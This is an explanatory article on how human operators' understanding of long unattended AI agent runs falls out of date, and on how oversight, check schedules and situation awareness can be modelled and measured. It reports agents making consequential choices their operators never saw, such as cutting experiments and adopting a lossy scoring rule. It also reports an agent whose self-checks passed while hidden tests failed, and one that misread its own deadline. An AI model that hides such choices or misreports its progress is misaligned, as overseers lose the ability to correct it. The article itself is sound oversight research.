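# Human oversight of long autonomous operations: how operators' understanding falls behind and how it can be kept current

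## What an operator has to know about a system that works unattended

Human oversight of long autonomous operations is the supervision of machines that work for hours or days with nobody watching them. The machine may be a ship, a spacecraft, an underwater vehicle or an AI agent, which is a program that uses a language model to carry out a multi-step task on its own. The operator is the person responsible for the machine, whether or not they are watching it. A run is one continuous stretch of the machine's work, from delegation to completion or recall. Operators decide whether to interrupt a run based on what they believe is happening in it, and those beliefs become outdated as the machine keeps working.

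Suh, Zhang and colleagues (2026) give an invented but realistic example in *Atlas*. A researcher asks an agent to find out why chain-of-thought prompting (having a language model write out its reasoning before it answers) raises accuracy on some reasoning benchmarks and not on others. By the next morning the agent has gone through more than 120 papers, generated 12 hypotheses, run 46 experiments and produced 166 reports. It has also cut the experiments from six model families to two and adopted a scoring threshold that throws away partially correct answers. The researcher saw neither choice. If the agent could carry on for another day, the researcher would have to decide whether to let it continue, redirect it or stop it without first reading all 166 reports.

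### Supervisory control

Engineers call this arrangement supervisory control, by analogy with a manager who gives general directives to staff. The staff turn the directives into detailed actions and pass summaries back up. *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior* (Sheridan and Hennessy, 1984) defines the term strictly: a person sets the initial conditions, makes occasional adjustments and receives information from a computer, while the computer closes the control loop. This means that the computer senses the results of its own actions and acts on them without waiting for the person. The overnight agent fits this definition well enough, since it runs an experiment, reads the result and picks the next one.

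Sheridan and Hennessy divide the human supervisor's role into five functions: planning, instructing the computer, monitoring it, intervening when necessary and learning from the experience. Monitoring and small adjustments alternate quickly, an intervention leads to new instructions after a longer delay, and the lessons of one job take longest to reach the plan for the next. A long unattended run removes the quick alternation, so any monitoring has to happen all at once when the operator returns. *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026) describes five runs in which an agent wrote a research paper, and in all five it records only two human actions, setting the access key and opening the terminal.

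Other versions of the list add a step between monitoring and intervening. *Interaction of Human Cognitive Models and Computer-based Models in Supervisory Control* (Sheridan, 1984) adds discovering when the machine has failed or finished, and a list from HFES, the professional society for human factors, adds diagnosing problems. Most of the trouble with unattended work arises at this step. Sheridan and Hennessy's simplest supervisor is an elevator operator who notices a passenger coming and presses the button that reopens the doors. The operator needs no diagnosis because the passenger is in plain view, whereas the researcher sees the night's work only through what the computer shows.

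### Situation awareness

In the morning, the researcher lacks situation awareness. Mica Endsley, a human-factors researcher, defined the term in 1988, and the National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) still uses her definition. Situation awareness has three levels: perceiving the relevant elements of a situation, comprehending what they mean, and projecting what will happen to them in the near future.

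In the overnight run, perception means knowing that four model families have dropped out and that a scoring threshold exists. A researcher can know both facts and miss their importance. Comprehension means realizing that the threshold may have caused the result. If chain-of-thought prompting turns wrong answers into half-right ones on some benchmark, a scoring rule that discards half-right answers will hide the improvement, and the agent will report that the technique fails on that benchmark. Projection means foreseeing that another day would add dozens more experiments with the same threshold and the same two families, and produce a conclusion about language models in general based on only a third of the families it should cover. The choice between continuing and redirecting the run depends mostly on projection, which requires both perception and comprehension.

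The evidence that situation awareness matters for performance is weaker than it looks. The National Academies cite a meta-analysis by Endsley that found 47 studies in which measures of situation awareness predicted how well people performed. Critics have objected that the analysis included only positive, statistically significant correlations. The studies therefore show that these measures can predict performance, but not how often they do.

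### Mental model and picture

Situation awareness depends on two kinds of belief. An operator's mental model is their general understanding of how the system works and what it tends to do. It changes slowly, through training and experience. The operator's picture is what they currently believe about this run, which they form from the mental model and the latest information. The National Academies make a similar distinction between fairly static mental models and "situation models" that need continual updating.

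An operator's mental model of a system can be right while their picture of its current state is wrong, or the reverse. A researcher who has used the same agent for months may know, correctly, that it narrows its experiments when they get expensive. At ten in the evening it was testing six model families, and the next morning the researcher still assumes six. The mental model is correct but the picture is ten hours old, although a good mental model should at least prompt the researcher to check. The operator of an underwater vehicle may have the opposite problem. They have just received its accurate position, depth and battery charge, but they believe it surfaces as soon as it loses its acoustic link. Its software actually makes it finish the current survey line first, so when the link drops the operator will search the wrong patch of sea. More frequent reports would help the researcher but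 would do little for the vehicle's operator, who needs to understand the software better.

### What the task state contains

The picture is of the task state, which is the set of facts about a run that hold at a given time. The table below sorts these facts into six kinds, using the overnight run as an example. The finished experiments, the research question, the narrowing to two families and the threshold come from Suh and colleagues' example; the other details were added for illustration.

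| Part of the task state | In the overnight run | When it would change the decision |
|---|---|---|
| Progress | 46 experiments done, ten still planned | The ten cannot alter the finding, so the run can stop |
| Failures | Three experiments crashed and left no data | All three tested the same hypothesis, which now looks refuted |
| Decisions taken | Six model families cut to two | The researcher wants a claim about models in general |
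| Assumptions | Partially correct answers carry no information | Chain-of-thought prompting mostly produces partial gains |
| Constraints in force | A spending cap from the evening before | The agent dropped four families to stay under it |
| Current aim | Explaining the difference between benchmarks | The agent has turned to raising scores instead |

The National Academies' committee gives a similar list of what people may need to know about an AI system: its status, assignments and goals, the status of its tasks, the validity of the underlying data, its confidence, its ability to do the task and its projected actions. The committee offers the list for researchers to consider, not as a tested specification.

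Constraints and aims deserve more attention than they usually get, because they can change during a project. *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026) describes a research agent that kept running while its user was disconnected. Between phases, its human supervisors rewrote its brief, archived the old version and presented the new one as the sole authority. A short rule in the agent's instructions, requiring it to base each proposal on a specific external reference, shifted its hypotheses from configuration tweaks to code changes. An operator who remembered only earlier instructions would have misjudged what the agent would try next.

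The agent's own account of a task can also differ from the task's actual state. The same study set up a small program to detect when computing jobs had finished, partly because the agent mistook queued jobs for running ones when it checked for itself. In three of the five runs in *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question*, after software automatically condensed the agent's conversation to save space, the agent treated an old message as new, although it had replied to it earlier, and so gave itself extra time, at most 260 seconds. The error was tiny, but an operator who relied on the agent's record would also have had the wrong deadline.

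### Why the operator needs only part of it

Sheridan and Hennessy start from the premise that a supervisor cannot be aware of every event in a complex, semiautonomous system, and might be unable to weigh all the relevant factors even with full access to them. They conclude that the system should supply the information appropriate to a particular decision, "but no more", in the most understandable form.

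An operator needs to know a fact if they would make a different choice had the fact been different. The researcher would do the same thing whether experiment 17 succeeded at once or crashed and succeeded on a second try, so they don't need to know about the crash. They do need to know that the scoring threshold dropped partial answers, because if it had kept them, the researcher might continue a run that they would otherwise redirect. Which facts an operator needs also depends on the choice they are making. An operator deciding whether to stop a run needs to know what it is costing and whether it is doing damage, while redirecting the run requires knowing which assumption to replace.

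People can apply the test only to facts they already know about. The researcher will not ask about a threshold whose existence they do not suspect. Suh and colleagues argue that questioning the agent in the morning is therefore not enough, because questions work when people know what they want to retrieve, and after a long run they also have to discover what deserves attention. Somebody or something else has to pick out the consequential choices, and may pick badly. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) introduces a benchmark that tests whether monitors can find consequential choices from a long run that the agent never brought to the user's attention.

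### The gap, and how it grows

The gap is the difference between the operator's picture and the actual task state. Drift is the growth of that gap over time.

Sheridan worked out a close formal relative of the gap in 1984. He treats what a person believes as a set of probabilities over possible states of the world, and he separates two properties of those beliefs. Knowledge, in his sense, is how specific they are: somebody who spreads belief evenly over four states has zero bits of it, and somebody certain of one state has two bits. Calibration is how well the beliefs match a reference, which can be the truth. One of his measures, strictly a measure of miscalibration, is the relative entropy

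$$C = \sum_i q_i \log_2 \frac{q_i}{p_i}$$

where $p_i$ is the probability the person gives to state $i$ and $q_i$ is the reference probability. (Base 2 gives the answer in bits.) When the reference is the plain truth, $q$ is 1 for the actual state and 0 for all others, and the sum shrinks to $\log_2(1/p)$ for the state that actually holds.

The gap can be calculated for a single question, such as whether the agent is still testing all six model families. In the evening the researcher looks, sees six, and is then 95% sure that the answer is yes. While the agent is still testing all six, the gap is $\log_2(1/0.95)$, about 0.07 bits. At two in the morning the agent drops four families. The researcher, asleep, still holds the same belief, and the gap is now $\log_2(1/0.05)$, about 4.3 bits. A colleague who never looked at the run and thinks the odds are even has a gap of 1 bit throughout. After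 the change, the researcher is worse off than the colleague, because the check left the researcher confident and nothing has since corrected that confidence. In Sheridan's terms the researcher still has more knowledge than the colleague, but that knowledge is wrong. If an operator gives a possibility zero probability and it happens, $C$ is infinite, and Sheridan points out that Bayesian updating cannot raise a probability of zero, however much evidence arrives.

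The measure doesn't account for what the states mean, so a mistaken belief about experiment 17 counts as much as a mistaken belief about the scoring threshold. The gap matters for oversight only where it covers facts relevant to decisions, even if the operator is badly out of date on everything else.

An agent can also depart from its assigned goal, which is often called drift too but is a separate problem. Such a departure can open a gap in the operator's understanding. If the overnight agent had stopped explaining the difference between benchmarks and started trying to raise scores, the researcher would have been wrong about its aim. But nothing in Suh and colleagues' example requires a departure, since cutting six families to two saves money and strict scoring is defensible. An agent can serve its goal faithfully all night and still take hundreds of steps that its operator knows nothing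 about. Conversely, an operator who notices a departure at once still has an accurate picture of the agent. Correcting the agent fixes a departure, but a gap closes only when the operator learns something. More monitoring may not help, because experiments have found that people who merely watch automation are slow to notice its failures.

### How long runs last now

There is little direct evidence on how long agents run. Suh and colleagues interviewed 12 researchers and research engineers who use coding agents daily or almost daily. Nine said the upper end of their typical runs was between four and eight hours. Two computational neuroscientists reported runs of more than 19 hours, and one person's runs took at most half an hour. These times are self-reported, but *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* reports logged times for five runs. The agents worked for 6.5 to 11.7 active hours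 before producing a draft, and one run included another 6.3 hours of waiting for usage limits to reset. Heavy users, at least, thus commonly leave research agents unattended for a working day or overnight.

A better-known set of figures, the "time horizons" published by METR, a research group in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, measures task difficulty in human hours. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the group estimates how long each test task takes a human expert, fits a curve to a model's success rate against that duration, and reads off the length at which the model succeeds half the time. An agent with a twelve-hour horizon may finish a twelve-hour task much faster than a person would, so the horizon doesn't show how long its operator will be away.

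Even as a measure of difficulty, the horizon is imprecise at the upper end. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, reports an estimate of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. METR calls its measurements unreliable above 16 hours, where most of that interval lies. When METR (2026) revised its tasks and testing software, its estimate rose by 55% for GPT-5 and by 11% for Claude Opus 4.5, though the models had not changed. Lee adds that the tasks are well defined and self-contained, while much real work is not. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that data from inside OpenAI and Google show agents handling far shorter tasks in practice than the benchmark suggests.

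The newest of those data come from OpenAI's assessment of its own research work, which also measures task length in human hours. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*, agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks without human intervention in October 2026, up from 23% in March. For four-to-eight-hour tasks, the share rose from 13% to 35%. Even by these estimates, which the company made about its own product, agents did not complete more than half of the tasks in either group without human intervention. TechRadar also notes that assignments that appear finished can contain mistakes that take people substantial work to correct.

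## How an operator's picture goes out of date between checks

An operator who understands a run perfectly when checking it can still be wrong about it later. The world may change, the agent may change its plan or lose part of the record it was working from, or somebody may update the software. Any of these can make a true belief false without the operator hearing about it.

### What changes while nobody is looking

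*Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008) distinguishes two ways in which an unmanned aerial vehicle (UAV), or drone, comes to need its operator. A single event such as an engine loss can create the need at once, or a system can degrade slowly, as when an inertial navigation system, which calculates position from the drone's own movements, loses accuracy. An operator who checks a minute before the engine fails has an outdated picture of the drone a minute later. Slow degradation is harder to catch because the position looks only slightly off at any one check.

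A coding agent's environment is mostly code, which the agent itself can break. In *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?*, Lyu, Yin and Zhang (2026) gave agents many hours to rebuild existing programs from scratch. They saved the code every ten minutes and scored it with tests hidden from the agents. In one run, a main agent and its subagents (helpers it starts and directs) rebuilt solar, a compiler. After an hour, the code passed 997 of 1,978 hidden tests. Over the next half hour, the main agent added two error checks that rejected valid programs, and 160 tests that had passed at minute 60 failed at minute 90. The agent re-ran its stored test cases after the changes, but they all passed because they were one-line programs too simple to trigger either check.

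The same run then stopped without any notification. The main agent took its last action at minute 141, and the software that should have prompted it to continue never did. The code stopped changing at minute 160 of a 240-minute budget, and the run finished with 910 tests passing. An operator who checked after an hour would have seen the best version the run produced and would have expected three more hours of improvement.

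Agents also lose information. A language model can attend to only a limited amount of text at once, so the software around it replaces older parts of a long conversation with a summary, which is called compaction. In *The Horizon Gap*, a survey of 1,547 papers on long-running agents, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) list losing track of an earlier decision as a typical failure on long tasks. They also note that summarizing or discarding intermediate state puts correctness at some risk. Suppose the operator set a spending cap in the evening and a summary at midnight left it out. The operator still believes the agent is working under the cap, and there is no visible sign that it isn't.

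Software updates mainly make the operator's mental model out of date. During the few weeks of Lyu and colleagues' study, Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, moved from version 0.147 to 0.154, and its default reasoning level dropped from "xhigh" to "high". A new language model can also overturn a rule of thumb. With GPT-5.6 Sol, a lone agent stopped after 32 minutes on average on 16 hard tasks, and an extra sentence telling it to start by probing the original program raised its score by 6.7 percentage points. With GPT-6.1 Sol, two generations later, the agent worked for 67 minutes before stopping, and the same sentence lowered the score by 1.5 points. An operator who had learned from the old model that the agent quits too early and needs a push would have been wrong about the new one.

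### A twenty-hour run

The least visible of these causes is when the agent changes its own working target, which Lyu and colleagues recorded in detail in one of their runs. A single agent using GPT-5.6 Sol spent 20 hours rebuilding delta, a program that displays the differences between versions of a file. The agent had the original program for comparison and 34 example inputs supplied with the task. Whenever it stopped, an automatic message told it to keep comparing the two programs on new inputs. The researchers scored the result with 949 hidden tests.

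At six hours, the agent's output matched the original's byte for byte on all 34 examples. With no mismatches left to fix, it began to make up its own examples. Between hours 12 and 13 it wrote a generator that produced 500 random cases in eight mock programming languages. Lyu and colleagues found that the share of edit-and-test cycles that fixed cases the agent had generated rose from 0.3% in the first six hours to 79% in the last six. Meanwhile, the number of additional hidden tests passed per cycle fell from 0.69 to 0.006, or about one for every 170 cycles. The program passed 706 of the 949 hidden tests at 10.5 hours and 714 at 20 hours.

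An operator who last looked at hour six would have seen 34 matches out of 34 and might have concluded that the program was almost finished. That was already false, since about a quarter of the hidden tests were still failing 14 hours later. The operator would also have believed that the agent was working through the supplied examples, and that the next few hours would produce roughly as much progress as the last few. Those two beliefs fitted the run up to hour six but not afterwards. Checking more often would have corrected them, but not the belief that the program was almost finished, because neither the agent nor an operator relying on the agent's checks had the hidden test results.

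To send the agent to work on a neglected feature such as "blame" (which shows who last changed each line), the operator would have needed to know where the failures were. They clustered in features that the agent had largely stopped visiting, including blame, submodules and navigation. In the agent's last 590 cycles, Lyu and colleagues found five that ran inputs on blame and none that ran inputs on the other two. A separate 4.3-hour run with several agents passed 143 of the 235 tests that the lone agent was still failing at the end, so many of the failures were fixable. The bill would have been enough for deciding to stop the run. At list prices the run cost \$260, and the last \$110 raised the score from 74.5% to 75.2%.

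Context loss did not cause the change. The software compacted the agent's conversation 15 times, and each summary identified the exact generated case the agent was working on. The agent was also following its instructions to try new inputs, so a monitor looking for broken instructions would have found nothing to flag.

This is a single run, and Lyu and colleagues chose it to illustrate a mechanism. They had picked delta for long runs because a lone agent scored lowest on it. The same narrowing also occurred on delta with the newer GPT-6.1 Sol. In one hour, an agent devoted 52 of its 55 comparisons to syntax highlighting, although only one of its 173 failing tests concerned the highlighting of programming languages. On the two other programs they ran for this long, agents that continued in the same session kept improving.

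### A simple model of staleness

How often an operator should check depends on how quickly their picture goes out of date. The model below illustrates this with invented numbers. Suppose that consequential changes, those that would alter the operator's decision, occur at random at an average rate of $\lambda$ per hour. The operator checks every $T$ hours, and each check brings them fully up to date. A single consequential change makes their picture wrong until the next check.

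The probability that nothing has changed $t$ hours after a check is $e^{-\lambda t}$, so the picture is wrong with probability $1 - e^{-\lambda t}$. Averaging that over the interval gives the share of time for which the picture is wrong:

$$W(T) = \frac{1}{T}\int_0^T \left(1 - e^{-\lambda t}\right)dt = 1 - \frac{1 - e^{-\lambda T}}{\lambda T}$$

With one change every two hours on average ($\lambda = 0.5$), the operator's picture is wrong about 21% of the time with hourly checks, 57% with checks every four hours and 75% with checks every eight.

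Checks cost something too. Let $c$ be the cost of one check and $L$ the loss for each hour that the picture is wrong. The total cost per hour is then $c/T + L\,W(T)$. When $\lambda T$ is small, $W(T)$ is close to $\lambda T/2$, because a change that falls within the interval arrives halfway through it on average. Setting the derivative of the total to zero gives the best interval:

$$T^* \approx \sqrt{\frac{2c}{\lambda L}}$$

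If a check takes ten minutes and all work done under a wrong picture is wasted ($L$ = 60 minutes per hour), the formula gives an interval of 49 minutes between checks. Minimizing the full expression gives about 57 minutes, because the formula's approximation overstates how fast errors build up.

| Time between checks | Share of time the picture is wrong | Total cost, in minutes per hour |
|---|---|---|
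| 15 minutes | 6% | 44 |
| 1 hour | 21% | 23 |
| 2 hours | 37% | 27 |
| 4 hours | 57% | 37 |
| 8 hours | 75% | 47 |

Checking every 15 minutes is almost as bad as checking every eight hours. Small departures from the best interval make little difference, and an operator who checked every 49 minutes instead of every 57 would lose about 1%.

The full expression has a minimum only if a check takes less than $L/\lambda$, which here is two hours. After a check, the operator's picture stays right for $1/\lambda$ hours on average, so the check cannot save more than the loss a wrong picture would cause over that time. If catching up on a night's work took three hours of reading, the operator in this model would do better never to catch up. Shorter checks are also worth doing more often, and cutting the time per check to a quarter halves the best interval.

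Lyu and colleagues' long runs give a rough idea of $\lambda$ for one kind of change, the temporary break, in which five or more passing tests fail across at least two saved versions and most of them later pass again. A lone agent had 0.27 breaks per hour with GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.05 with GPT-6.1 Sol. By the square-root formula, an operator could leave the newer agent alone about 2.3 times as long as the older one. That is too long if the operator counts only breaks, because the count misses changes that break nothing, such as the change of target in the twenty-hour run.

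### Where the model fails

Consequential changes are often tied to particular events in a run. In the twenty-hour run, the agent changed its target when it ran out of mismatches in the supplied examples. An operator could have predicted that the mismatches would run out, though not when. Instructing the agent to pause once all 34 examples matched would have let the operator catch the change sooner than most fixed schedules of checks.

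The assumption that each check brings the operator fully up to date is probably the weakest, because reports do not restore full knowledge. If each check has only an even chance of correcting a wrong picture, an operator who checks every hour has a wrong picture about 44% of the time instead of 21%.

The model overstates the problem when changes are later reversed. If an agent breaks ten tests and repairs them an hour later, the operator's old belief becomes true again without a check. The loss per hour also varies. A false belief about an experiment that nobody will use causes no loss, while an operator may have only minutes to correct one about a drone flying toward an air-defense site. Many operators also can't choose $T$, because they are asleep or their vehicle is underwater and out of contact.

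### Sampling theory and the age of information

In 1970, Sheridan studied the general problem of how long a supervisor should wait between samples of a process to maximize a payoff, assuming the supervisor resets the controls after each sample using the best information available. He used preposterior analysis, a Bayesian method for valuing information before collecting it. The supervisor considers each result the next sample might bring, works out how much it would improve the decision, and weights these improvements by their probabilities. Sampling is worthwhile if the sum exceeds the payoff lost by sampling. The staleness model is a much cruder calculation of the same kind, and it penalizes the operator for being wrong whether or not they could have done anything about it. In Sheridan's version, a sample is valuable only insofar as the supervisor can act on it, so checking a vehicle that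 will accept no commands until it surfaces has no value for control, however old the operator's picture is.

*Supervisory sampling and control* describes an experiment in which people predicted a randomly wandering signal and chose when to look at it. Their score combined a penalty for looking with the squared error of their predictions. They departed from the optimal strategy in several consistent ways. Operators' own sense of when to check therefore seems a poor substitute for a schedule, though predicting a random signal is very different from supervising an agent.

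Communication engineers measure staleness by the age of information, which is the time since the system generated the newest update that has reached the receiver. It grows steadily and drops when a fresh update arrives, so an operator who gets an instantaneous update every $T$ hours has information that is $T/2$ hours old on average. This age grows even if nothing has changed. A later measure, the age of incorrect information, stays at zero while the receiver's information is right and starts counting when it becomes wrong. When the researcher who saw six model families at ten in the evening looked again at eight the next morning, the information from the first check was ten hours old. The agent had dropped four of the families at two in the morning, so the age of incorrect information was six hours.

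As checks become rarer, the average age of incorrect information grows faster than the average age of information. In the staleness model with $\lambda = 0.5$, moving from hourly to eight-hourly checks raises the average age of information eightfold, from 30 minutes to four hours, but raises the average age of incorrect information about 34-fold, from 4.4 minutes to 2.5 hours. If an agent keeps running new experiments that rely on a bad scoring threshold, the damage grows the longer the error stands, so the age of incorrect information is the better guide to it. In that case, the percentages in the table understate how harmful long intervals are.

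### One operator, several runs

An operator who spends ten minutes on a run and can leave it for the next fifty has time to supervise others. Robotics researchers have worked out how many. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, measure a robot's autonomy by its neglect time, which Cummings and Mitchell define as how long an operator can expect to ignore the robot before its performance drops below a set threshold. Interaction time is how long the operator then needs to bring performance back up. The number of robots that one person can handle is the fan-out:

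$$FO = \frac{NT}{IT} + 1$$

With a neglect time $NT$ of 50 minutes and an interaction time $IT$ of 10 minutes, the fan-out is six. This is an upper limit, because six ten-minute visits fill the whole hour. Cummings and Mitchell cite several studies in which performance got significantly worse once operators were busy more than 70% of the time. At 70%, an operator has time for only four full visits an hour.

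Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out*, also rearrange the formula to compute interaction effort from measurements of fan-out and of how long a robot stays active. This is useful because much of that effort is mental and hard to measure directly. Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues (2005), in *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments*, use the related concept of neglect tolerance to work out how a robot's autonomy and its interface together determine the operator's free time.

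Neglect time describes the machine's performance, though, and is a poor guide to what the operator believes. The twenty-hour run's performance never fell, and it ended at its highest score, so its neglect time never ran out. But an operator who had last looked at hour six would have been badly wrong about it for most of the run.

Fan-out also assumes that the operator notices at once when a machine needs attention. Cummings and Mitchell tested this with 12 people, most of them officer cadets or serving military personnel. Each supervised four simulated drones on a mission to destroy air defenses. The drones flew planned routes by themselves. The operator watched for trouble, changed plans when targets or threats moved and, in most versions, gave the orders to arm and fire. Each person did two half-hour sessions, one with seven events that required replanning and one with 13.

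On average, the drones waited 81.5 seconds while the operator dealt with them, 35.0 seconds in line while the operator dealt with another drone, and 263.7 seconds because the operator had not realized they needed anything. This last kind of waiting made up 63% of all waiting in the easier sessions and 72% in the harder ones. The operators' understanding fell behind even though they had the displays in front of them for the whole half hour.

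Cummings and Mitchell add the waiting to the bottom of the fan-out formula:

$$FO = \frac{NT}{IT + WT} + 1$$

Here $WT$ is the time a machine spends waiting in line or waiting for the operator to notice it. In the example above, if the operator takes 15 minutes on average to notice that a run needs them, the fan-out falls from six to three. In the drone experiment, the predicted capacity for the harder sessions fell by between 36% and 67%, depending on the software that supported the operator. The drop was 36% with the most automated version, in which the computer armed and fired by itself unless the operator vetoed it within 30 seconds. That version left operators with little to do by hand, but they still missed drones that needed them.

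The size of these effects is uncertain. Only three people used each version of the software, and the differences in lost awareness between versions were not statistically significant overall, though the difference between easy and hard sessions was. The simulation also ran several times faster than real time, so its times in seconds don't carry over to real missions. Cummings and Mitchell inferred that an operator had lost awareness when a drone needed help and the operator was doing nothing. This method wrongly includes operators who had noticed the problem and were still thinking about it, and leaves out those who missed it because they were busy with another drone.

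One version of the software highlighted upcoming busy periods and recommended schedule changes to relieve them. In the harder sessions, its users lost significantly more time to missed problems than users of the most automated version, because they had become fixated on perfecting the schedule. Crandall, Cummings and colleagues (2011) argue in *Computing the Effects of Operator Attention Allocation in Human Control of Multiple Robots* that systems like these need technology to help operators direct their attention to the right tasks at the right times. The recommendations were an early attempt at this, but they kept operators focused on future bottlenecks while drones waited for help.

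Cummings and Mitchell could not measure how long an operator takes to get reoriented after switching to a different drone, because their software recorded when the operator clicked on a drone but not when they understood its situation. This additional delay could take up much of the visit when an operator returns to an agent after hours away. If it lengthened a 10-minute visit to 20 minutes, the fan-out in the example would drop from 6 to 3.5, even if the operator noticed every problem immediately.

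## Measuring the gap between what operators believe and what is true

Cummings and Mitchell could only infer their drone operators' beliefs from their actions. A more direct method is to ask operators a probe, which is a question about the task state to which the researcher knows the answer, such as how many model families an agent is still testing.

Mantua (2023), in *Scientific Measurement of Situation Awareness in Operational Testing*, notes that new systems often have to maintain or improve their operators' situation awareness, but testers have no single standard method for measuring it. *Measuring Situation Awareness* (2026), a review of 14 earlier reviews, counts 38 tools. The best known are SAGAT, SPAM and SART.

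### SAGAT

The Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT), which Endsley devised, is normally used in a simulator. Researchers first work out what the operator needs to know and write questions for each level of awareness. At a random moment they freeze the simulation and blank the displays. The operator answers 10 to 15 questions from memory, within about two minutes, and the simulation resumes. Researchers might ask a drone operator how much fuel drone 2 has (perception), whether that is enough to reach its target and return (comprehension), and which drone will next come within range of a missile site (projection). They compare the answers with those of experts who had full knowledge of the situation.

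Under the published protocol, researchers should freeze each scenario at least two or three times, three to six minutes apart, with no freezes in the first three minutes. They should also not combine scores across levels, because an operator who knows every fuel reading but can't tell which drone is in danger would then get a respectable total.

Human-factors researchers Nadine Sarter and David Woods objected in 1995 that stopping a simulation to ask questions may disturb the awareness researchers want to measure. The questions may also remind operators of facts they weren't thinking about. Endsley's 2021 meta-analysis found no harm to performance or workload in any of the 11 studies that checked for it. This partly answers the worry about interruption, but not the worry about reminders, since a reminder could improve performance.

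SAGAT also depends on memory because the displays are blank. An operator who checks the fuel gauge whenever it matters, without memorizing the reading, gets no credit for knowing where to look. Endsley found no relationship between SAGAT scores and working memory, so SAGAT doesn't seem to be just a memory test, but it still doesn't measure this skill.

The choice of probes depends on expert judgment. *Measuring Situation Awareness* points out that published studies may use better probes than people do in practice, which would make SAGAT look more accurate than it usually is.

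### SPAM

In the Situation Present Assessment Method (SPAM), the researcher asks the operator one question at a time while the task keeps running and the displays stay on. The operator can delay answering until a convenient moment. The researcher records whether the answer is right and how long it took. Because operators can look most answers up, much of the evidence about what they know comes from the response time. Operators who already know the answer reply at once, those who know where to find it take a little longer, and those who have lost track have to search.

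Answering questions during a task is extra work. In Endsley's meta-analysis, six of the 15 studies that examined this found that SPAM harmed performance or raised workload. SPAM scores also correlate with workload, so a slow answer may come from a busy operator who understands the situation well. Letting operators postpone questions creates another bias, because they tend to answer in quiet moments, when they probably know most.

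### SART

The Situation Awareness Rating Technique (SART) is a set of scales on which operators rate their own awareness after a task. It is inexpensive, does not interrupt the task and can be used in any field, but it seems to measure confidence more than awareness. Most studies that compared SART with SAGAT or SPAM found no significant correlation. In one study that measured people's accuracy and confidence in answering probes, SART ratings correlated positively with confidence and negatively with accuracy. People may also rate their awareness higher after a success, regardless of what they knew during the task.

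Operators' ratings of their own understanding are seriously flawed as a measure for unattended runs. A researcher who went to bed believing that the agent was testing six model families would still rate their understanding highly in the morning if they didn't know the agent had changed what it was testing. User ratings of new reporting tools have the same weakness.

Trained observers can also rate an operator's behavior, and eye trackers can record where the operator looks, but neither method is useful while the operator is asleep.

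### Is SAGAT better than SPAM?

Endsley's meta-analysis found SAGAT more sensitive than SPAM. Sensitivity was the share of studies in which a method detected a difference that theory predicted, such as one between two kinds of automation. It was 85.5% for SAGAT, across 152 studies, and 64% for SPAM. Among the 64 studies that used SAGAT as intended, it was 94%. To count, though, a study needed an adequate sample, and small studies are the most likely to miss a real difference. The 94% therefore can't be fairly compared with SPAM's 64% unless the small SPAM studies are removed too. All the favorable evidence on SAGAT in *Measuring Situation Awareness* comes from reviews by Endsley, who invented SAGAT, although the reviews cover more than 200 studies by many different researchers.

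The case that SAGAT predicts performance better is much weaker. Endsley reported mean correlations with performance of 0.46 for SAGAT and 0.41 for SPAM, but she included only correlations that were positive and at least marginally significant, and critics objected to this. *Statistical Significance Filtering Overestimates Effects and Impedes Falsification* (Bakdash, Marusich and colleagues, 2020) collected all 241 correlations reported in detail in 38 of her papers. More than half were not significant, and the mean correlation across all the measures fell from 0.46 to 0.29.

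The filter would have produced a high average almost regardless of the true correlation. The median study had 24 participants, and at that size a correlation must reach about 0.27 to count as even marginally significant. Endsley also gave a paper full marks for predictiveness if any one of its correlations was significant. If the true correlation is 0.29, a study of 24 people has a 41% chance of finding a given correlation significant. With three independent correlations, the chance that at least one is significant is $1 - 0.59^3$, or about 79%. The difference between 0.46 and 0.41 is therefore no reason to choose SAGAT, though SAGAT's greater sensitivity may be one.

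### Measuring the mental model

SAGAT and SPAM mostly test an operator's understanding of the current situation. An operator's mental model is harder to test, and the National Academies' committee says that mental models shared by a team can be quite difficult to measure objectively.

One method is to test operators' predictions. A researcher replays an old run, stops just before a decision, gives the operator all the facts up to that point and asks what the system will do next. Since the operator has the facts, a wrong answer suggests a faulty mental model. This would expose the operator who thinks the underwater vehicle surfaces as soon as it loses its acoustic link. The researcher has to choose real decision points. If an agent carries on at 95% of its steps, an operator can score 95% by always answering "it will carry on", without understanding the agent. An agent may also act differently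 when restarted from the same point. If it narrows its experiments in 14 of 20 restarts, the best prediction is a 70% chance of narrowing.

Researchers can instead ask the operator to explain the system, and check the explanation against a list of facts written beforehand. An open question reveals less to the operator than a probe does, and it can uncover false beliefs that nobody had thought to ask about. But people who explain things well will score better, and some operators can handle a system correctly without being able to describe it.

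In a concept map, the operator writes down the parts of a system and draws labeled links between them, such as "lost acoustic link" leading to "finish the survey line". A simple score is the number of links that the operator's map shares with an expert's, divided by the number of distinct links across both maps. If the expert draws ten links, the operator draws eight and six match, the score is 6/12, or 0.5. Every link counts equally, so a mistake that sends the vehicle's search to the wrong patch of sea would lower the operator's score very little. The method also needs an expert whose own map is right, and such an expert may not exist for an AI agent whose model changes every few months.

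### What the record contains, what the report makes available and what the person holds

Suppose that in the morning the researcher doesn't know about the scoring threshold. The agent's software may never have recorded it, the report may have left it out even though it was recorded, or the researcher may have missed it on page 40 of the report, or read it and forgotten it. These problems call for better logging, better reports and better briefings respectively, and a low score on a probe doesn't show which is needed.

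Asking three people the same probe questions can show where information was lost. One has the full execution record and plenty of time, another can consult only the report, and the third is the operator, who answers from memory. Suppose that, out of 20 probes, the person with the record answers 18, the person with the report 11 and the operator 8, and that everything the operator knows came from the report. Then two facts were not recorded, seven were recorded but left out of the report, and three were in the report but the operator didn't know them. A better report could recover seven facts, while more careful reading could recover only three.

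Operators also know things that weren't in any report. If two of the operator's eight right answers came from experience with the agent and weren't in the report, the operator learned only six facts from the report and missed five. Researchers therefore have to compare the answers probe by probe, not just subtract the totals.

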